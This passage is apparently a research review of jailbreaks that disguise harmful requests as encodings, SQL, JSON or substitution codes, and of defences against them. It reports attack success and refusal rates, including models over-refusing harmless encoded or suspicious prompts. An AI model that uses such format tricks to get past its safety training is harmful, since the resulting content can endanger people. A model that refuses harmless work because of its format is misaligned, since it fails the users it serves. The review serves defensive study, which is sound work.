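where *r* is the refusal rate for each group. A model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones has a gap of 100 percentage points. A model that refuses everything has a gap of zero, and so does one that refuses nothing.

Four small open models received 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes from JailbreakBench, first as plain text and then with letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets. The encoded prompts also had a wrapper that told the model about the encoding and asked it to work with the text.

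| Model | Refusals in plain text (harmful / harmless) | Harm gap | Refusals when encoded (harmful / harmless) | Harm gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% / 10% | 82 | 99% / 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% / 11% | 81 | 91% / 30% | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% / 16% | 79 | 93% / 48% | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% / 1% | 37 | 91% / 63% | 28 |

Under the encoding, Llama stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual test can't detect this because it uses only harmful prompts, on which the four models look almost equally safe and Llama looks the safest. They take no position on whether refusing all encoded text is wrong, since few legitimate users send it.

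The wrapper caused most of Llama's change. Putting it around unencoded text raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%. On Qwen, the wrapper made almost no difference, and the altered letters caused the change. This is relevant to the invented notations because those requests also come with a long explanation of how to read them.

The size of the effect also depended on the encoding. Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones when they were written in a bold mathematical alphabet. Mistral refused every request in that alphabet because it couldn't read the letters, so its perfect score on harmful requests isn't evidence that it detected harm.

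StructTransform reports no results for harmless prompts in any of its formats, so Claude's 81% refusal rate for JSON could reflect recognized harm or distrust of the format. If Claude refused 5% of harmless requests written as JSON schemas, the difference between the two rates would be 76 points, and it would be recognizing harm quite well despite the format. If it refused 80% of them, the difference would be one point. The same uncertainty applies to its refusals of Sylph and Symlogix, so those results can't settle the argument about pattern matching. Recognizing harm in a new notation would be evidence against pattern matching, while refusing the notation itself would be another case of judging a request by its form.

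The missing comparison matters much less for SQL. Claude refused 7.9% of the harmful SQL prompts, so its harm gap could be at most 7.9 points, even if it refused none of the harmless ones. For GPT-4o the limit is 1.2 points. Whatever the two models recognized in the harmful queries, they rarely refused them, though some of their replies may have been harmless records.

### Skill and safety after rewriting

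Mismatched generalization implies that rewriting a request should damage a model's safety more than its skill. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) measured both in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*. They rewrote prompts with simple, reversible substitution codes, taught models to use a code through fine-tuning or examples in the prompt, and compared results on plain and coded prompts. They tested skill with 100 questions from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, science and school mathematics. Their safety measure was the number of harmful answers to 100 requests from AdvBench.

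The results for GPT-4.1 mini show why the teaching step matters. Before fine-tuning, the model could not use the code, so it scored zero on all three coded skill tests and gave no harmful answers in code. After fine-tuning, it scored ten points lower in code than in plain text on general knowledge, but one point higher on science and five points higher on mathematics. Its rate of harmful answers was 13.3% in plain text and 74.3% in code.

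The high figure needs some caution because the fine-tuning data included coded harmful examples. Li and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3 8B on harmless coded data only. Its skill scores in plain text and in code were all within three points of each other, but its rate of harmful answers was 1.7% in plain text and 40.3% in code. The low plain-text rate suggests that the fine-tuning had not simply worn away the model's safety training. Adding coded harmful examples raised the rate in code to as much as 79.7%.

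The same pattern was weaker in models that learned the code from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. Gemini 3 Flash's share of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%, while it lost at most 7.3 points on any skill test. Claude 4 Sonnet's share rose from 0% to 12.0%, with a larger drop in general knowledge. The skill tests partly provide the harmless comparison that StructTransform lacks, because a model that correctly answers coded mathematics questions is not refusing everything in code.

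When Li and colleagues deleted more and more characters from the coded text, Llama's skill-test scores and its rate of harmful answers both fell to almost zero. That fits the idea that an attack works only if the model can read the prompt. With random insertions at the highest level of noise, however, the model failed nearly every skill question but still gave harmful answers to 36% of the requests, so the skill tests don't fully measure what a model needs to understand to comply.

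These codes change characters, which StructTransform would class as a content transformation, and the models needed special preparation to read them. Models need no such preparation for SQL, because they learn it in pretraining. A comparable test would put ordinary exam questions into SQL and check how many Claude still answers correctly, but Yoosuf and colleagues measured only harmful requests.

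## Defences and the evidence on newer models

Yoosuf and colleagues tested two research defences on StructTransform Bench, which contains eight rewritten versions of each request. Both defences are retrained versions of Llama 3 8B, which the team also tested without any added defence. Other researchers leave the model unchanged and check the prompt, usually by restating it in a simpler form.

### Training on internal states

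Each layer of a language model turns the prompt into long lists of numbers called activations. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training work on these activations, so in principle they depend less on how an attacker words a request.

Circuit breakers disrupt the activations that lead to a harmful answer. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* trains a model until its activations on examples of harmful answers no longer resemble the original model's. Training on ordinary examples preserves the rest of its behaviour. If an attack gets the model to begin a harmful answer, the model should be unable to continue. The paper reports much lower success rates for a wide range of unseen attacks, with almost no loss on two tests of general ability.

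Ordinary adversarial training shows a model attack prompts and teaches it to refuse them, but this often fails against other kinds of attack. Latent adversarial training finds changes to the model's activations that cause bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well despite them. According to *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, developers can do this without knowing what a future attack will look like. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness* (2024) describes a targeted version that protected against jailbreaks better than R2D2, an earlier defence, and used far less computing power.

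On StructTransform Bench, the combined attacks at first scored zero on all the Llama 3 8B models, including the undefended one, which could not parse the layered prompts. The zeros therefore did not show that the defences worked. When Yoosuf and colleagues switched to a version that small models could parse, the union score across the eight versions rose to 90% or more. Latent adversarial training still lowered the success of every combined attack, and the researchers called it "surprisingly resilient".

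The union score counts a request as broken if any one attack succeeds, so it makes a defence that blocks most prompts look weaker than it is. If eight independent attacks each worked 25% of the time, the defence would stop three-quarters of the prompts but still get a union score of about 90%. The claim in the preprint's abstract that most existing defences "fail with perfect ASR" (attack success rate) is based on this kind of score.

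The benchmark has no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether either defence also makes a model refuse harmless requests. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reports that circuit breakers raised a model's refusals from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound suspicious. Tests of general ability can easily miss this effect, since few of their questions sound dangerous. Latent adversarial training may have a similar effect, in which case some of its resilience would come from a general tendency to refuse odd prompts, whether or not they are harmful.

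### Translating the request first

Broomfield and colleagues define a goal for defences against changes of form. Their definition uses a rule, M, that pairs each input in one set with an input in another set that has the same meaning and is equally harmful. A system is "M-link safe" if a safe response to one input in a pair guarantees a safe response to the other. They call the general problem structural safety.

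If M pairs each English request with its SQL version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly doesn't meet the definition, since it refused almost all the requests in English but answered most of them when they were written as SQL. However, the definition only requires consistency, so a model can meet it by refusing everything or by giving a harmful answer to every request in every format.

Their defence, the Structure Rewriting Guardrail, has four steps:

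1. A language model restates the prompt as a plain English instruction, without answering it.
2. The main model answers the English instruction.
3. A refusal detector checks that answer. If it is a refusal, the user receives it and the process stops.
4. Otherwise, the main model answers the original prompt.

With the bread query, the first step would produce something like "List three ways to bake bread at home". The main model would answer this, then go back to the SQL and return a table. Using the original prompt in the last step protects users with harmless requests from a poor translation. But if the translation leaves out the harmful part of a request, the original still reaches the main model. Broomfield and colleagues therefore recommend a translator at least as capable as the main model. An attack works only if the main model understands the prompt, so an equally capable translator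 should understand it too.

The test used GPT-4o as both the guardrail's translator and the main model. It compared the guardrail with NeMo Guardrails, a widely used Nvidia toolkit in which a language model moderates the conversation. False alarms are harmless prompts that the system refused.

| System | Attack success rate | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| With NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
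| With the rewriting guardrail | 6% | 17% |
| Rewriting check by itself | 14% | 6% |

The last row leaves out GPT-4o's own refusals of the original prompts. Most of the guardrail's 17% false alarm rate seems to come from GPT-4o itself, which refused 13% of the harmless prompts without the guardrail. The harmless set had only 90 instructions in two formats, so the rise of four percentage points amounts to about seven prompts.

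All of these prompts used images. Broomfield and colleagues did not test SQL or JSON, which should be easier to translate than text scattered over several pictures.

### Translation against query attacks

Zou and colleagues tested translation as a defence against QueryAttack, their own attack using query formats. They asked the target model to identify the request in the query, describe it in ordinary language and then respond to that description. The model did all of this in a single reply, with no separate refusal check. They used 50 harmful requests, each written in the style of Python, C++ and SQL, and compared the method with two older defences, paraphrasing the prompt and making random edits to it.

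| Model | No defence | Paraphrasing | Random edits | Translating first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 94% | 100% | 36% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 92% | 72% | 86–94% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 90% | 70–72% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82% | 68% | 54–66% | 76% |

Zou and colleagues report a drop of 74 percentage points for Gemini, but a fall from 100% to 36% is 64 points. Their average drop for the three models that benefited should therefore be 60 points, not 63.

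Having the model translate the query before answering worked much better than the older defences on three of the four models. This fits the weaker explanation of the StructTransform results, that a model can detect the harm in a query but often answers anyway. But the defence also makes the model reason before it answers, which might help on its own, as it may have for o1. Testing a version that asked for reasoning without translation would have separated the two effects.

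The defence barely worked on GPT-3.5, where the number of harmful requests that succeeded fell only from 41 to 38. The model may have translated the requests badly, or translated them well and answered anyway. Even on the other models, about a third of the requests still succeeded in at least one of the three styles. The comparison covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how often the defence would block harmless ones.

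### Checking what a summary loses

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs that a prompt contains a disguised harmful request. A language model first breaks the prompt down into a structured summary. A second step rebuilds the prompt from the summary alone, and a third compares the reconstruction with the original. If a disguise kept the harmful part out of the summary, that part will also be missing from the reconstruction, and the mismatch counts as evidence of a disguise. A separate check looks for open harm in the original prompt, and DoubtProbe blocks the request if the prompt fails either check.

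This makes DoubtProbe less dependent on a perfect translation than the rewriting guardrail is. If the translator misses the harmful content, the attack gets past the guardrail, but DoubtProbe can still flag the request because of the omission.

Yin and colleagues tested the defence on CodeAttack, which hides requests in unfinished programs, with Qwen2.5 72B as the target. They measured false alarms on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, and on harmless prompts that sound suspicious, made with OR-Bench's method. They also tested three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe.

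| Defence | CodeAttack success rate | False alarms, everyday prompts | False alarms, suspicious-sounding prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| DoubtProbe | 0.1% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.8% | 71.3% | 46.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5.3% | 83.4% | 78.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.0% | 10.3% | 0.4% |

The 15.2% figure for Qwen looks too low, because the paper's figures for CodeAttack's four disguised categories, which are equal in size, average 30.1%. The same calculation reproduces the paper's overall figure for Llama 3.1 70B, where DoubtProbe cut the success rate from 64.6% to 0.4%. If 30.1% is right, DoubtProbe reduced the success rate on Qwen by more than reported.

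The Llama Guard results are also odd. A working classifier would be unlikely to block 83.4% of everyday instructions, or to block more of those than of the suspicious-sounding prompts, as Llama Guard 4 reportedly did. A fault in the set-up may explain some of this, so the table is weak evidence against classifiers in general.

DoubtProbe combines two checks that help against different attacks. With only the direct check for harm, CodeAttack succeeded 8.7% of the time. With only the reconstruction check, CodeAttack succeeded 0.4% of the time, but role-play prompts from an older collection succeeded 42.3% of the time, almost as often as with no defence. The role-play prompts are in fluent English, so summarising them loses little. Attackers who could revise their prompts in response to the full defence succeeded on 4% to 22% of 100 requests, depending on the method.

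### Screening the reply

A classifier can also screen the model's reply before the user sees it. This method seems well suited to structured requests, because a reply to an SQL query often contains ordinary sentences, even if they are in a table. In QueryAttack, the model answers in plain language.

The fairly good agreement between the StructTransform judge and human reviewers is some evidence that this could work. But the judge had the advantage of also seeing the original request in plain English. A provider would see only the query, unless it translated the query first.

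Claude and GPT-4o may already have had classifier filters when jailbreaks written as SQL succeeded against them. Those results can't show how well a particular classifier works, because the filters active at the time are unknown.

### Costs for ordinary users

The rewriting guardrail requires the most steps for harmless requests. The system has to translate the request into English, answer the translation, check that answer for a refusal and then answer the original. If the model refuses the English version of a harmful request, the system skips the last step. Since most requests are harmless, most users' requests would need nearly the maximum amount of processing.

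DoubtProbe runs its checks while the main model writes its reply, and holds the reply back until the checks finish. Yin and colleagues measured a delay of 5%, although they timed just five harmless and five harmful prompts. Running the checks in parallel saves time, but each request still uses more computing power because it needs several extra model calls.

False alarms are a greater worry for people who work with code and data. Suppose a security analyst writes a query for the subject lines of phishing emails that staff reported in May. A careless translation might drop the words "that staff reported" and become "List phishing emails", which a model could take as a request to write some. DoubtProbe could also raise false alarms, because a summary of a long program or a large schema will leave out many harmless details, and the comparison might treat those gaps as suspicious.

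None of these tests measured false alarms on a dedicated set of harmless SQL queries, JSON schemas or programs. DoubtProbe's false-alarm rates of about 2% come from general English instructions, and the rate on everyday prompts rose to 6.8% when Llama 3.1 70B ran the defence.

### Anthropic's models of 2026

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models much newer than those in StructTransform: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It used 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, confirmed it.

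| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated search over many prompts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion in a single prompt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The rewriting attacks covered only part of the test set. The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worse than Fable 5 on both attacks it was tested on. Some of the gap may be because Franco used a different model to write the attacks against Fable 5.1.

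Fable 5 also replied less often, returning an empty response to 43.9% of the search and persuasion attempts, compared with 9.0% for Opus 4.8. Among search attempts that got a reply, success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Franco treats the empty responses as the model declining to engage, but a filter outside the model could also produce them.

The bottom row is the most relevant to StructTransform. Franco tried six fixed disguises on every request, including character encoding, ciphers and role-play. They succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5. Since one request could account for several successes, the disguises broke at most 1.0% and 0.2% of the requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 29 disguises of the Jailbroken attack had together broken 34.0%. The requests, disguises and judges differ, but a gap this large suggests real progress against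 well-known tricks.

Franco concludes that obfuscation alone is "no longer a viable attack against frontier models". The tests don't support so broad a claim, because the disguises listed in the study include no SQL, JSON or graph queries. The fixed disguises are mostly content transformations, so the results don't show whether the conclusion also holds for structured formats.

A search of arXiv found no test of StructTransform on any model released in 2026. The nearest evidence is that Li, Sovrano and colleagues' substitution codes worked on Gemini 3 Flash. A model may therefore resist familiar disguises and still be vulnerable to a format its developers did not train it on.
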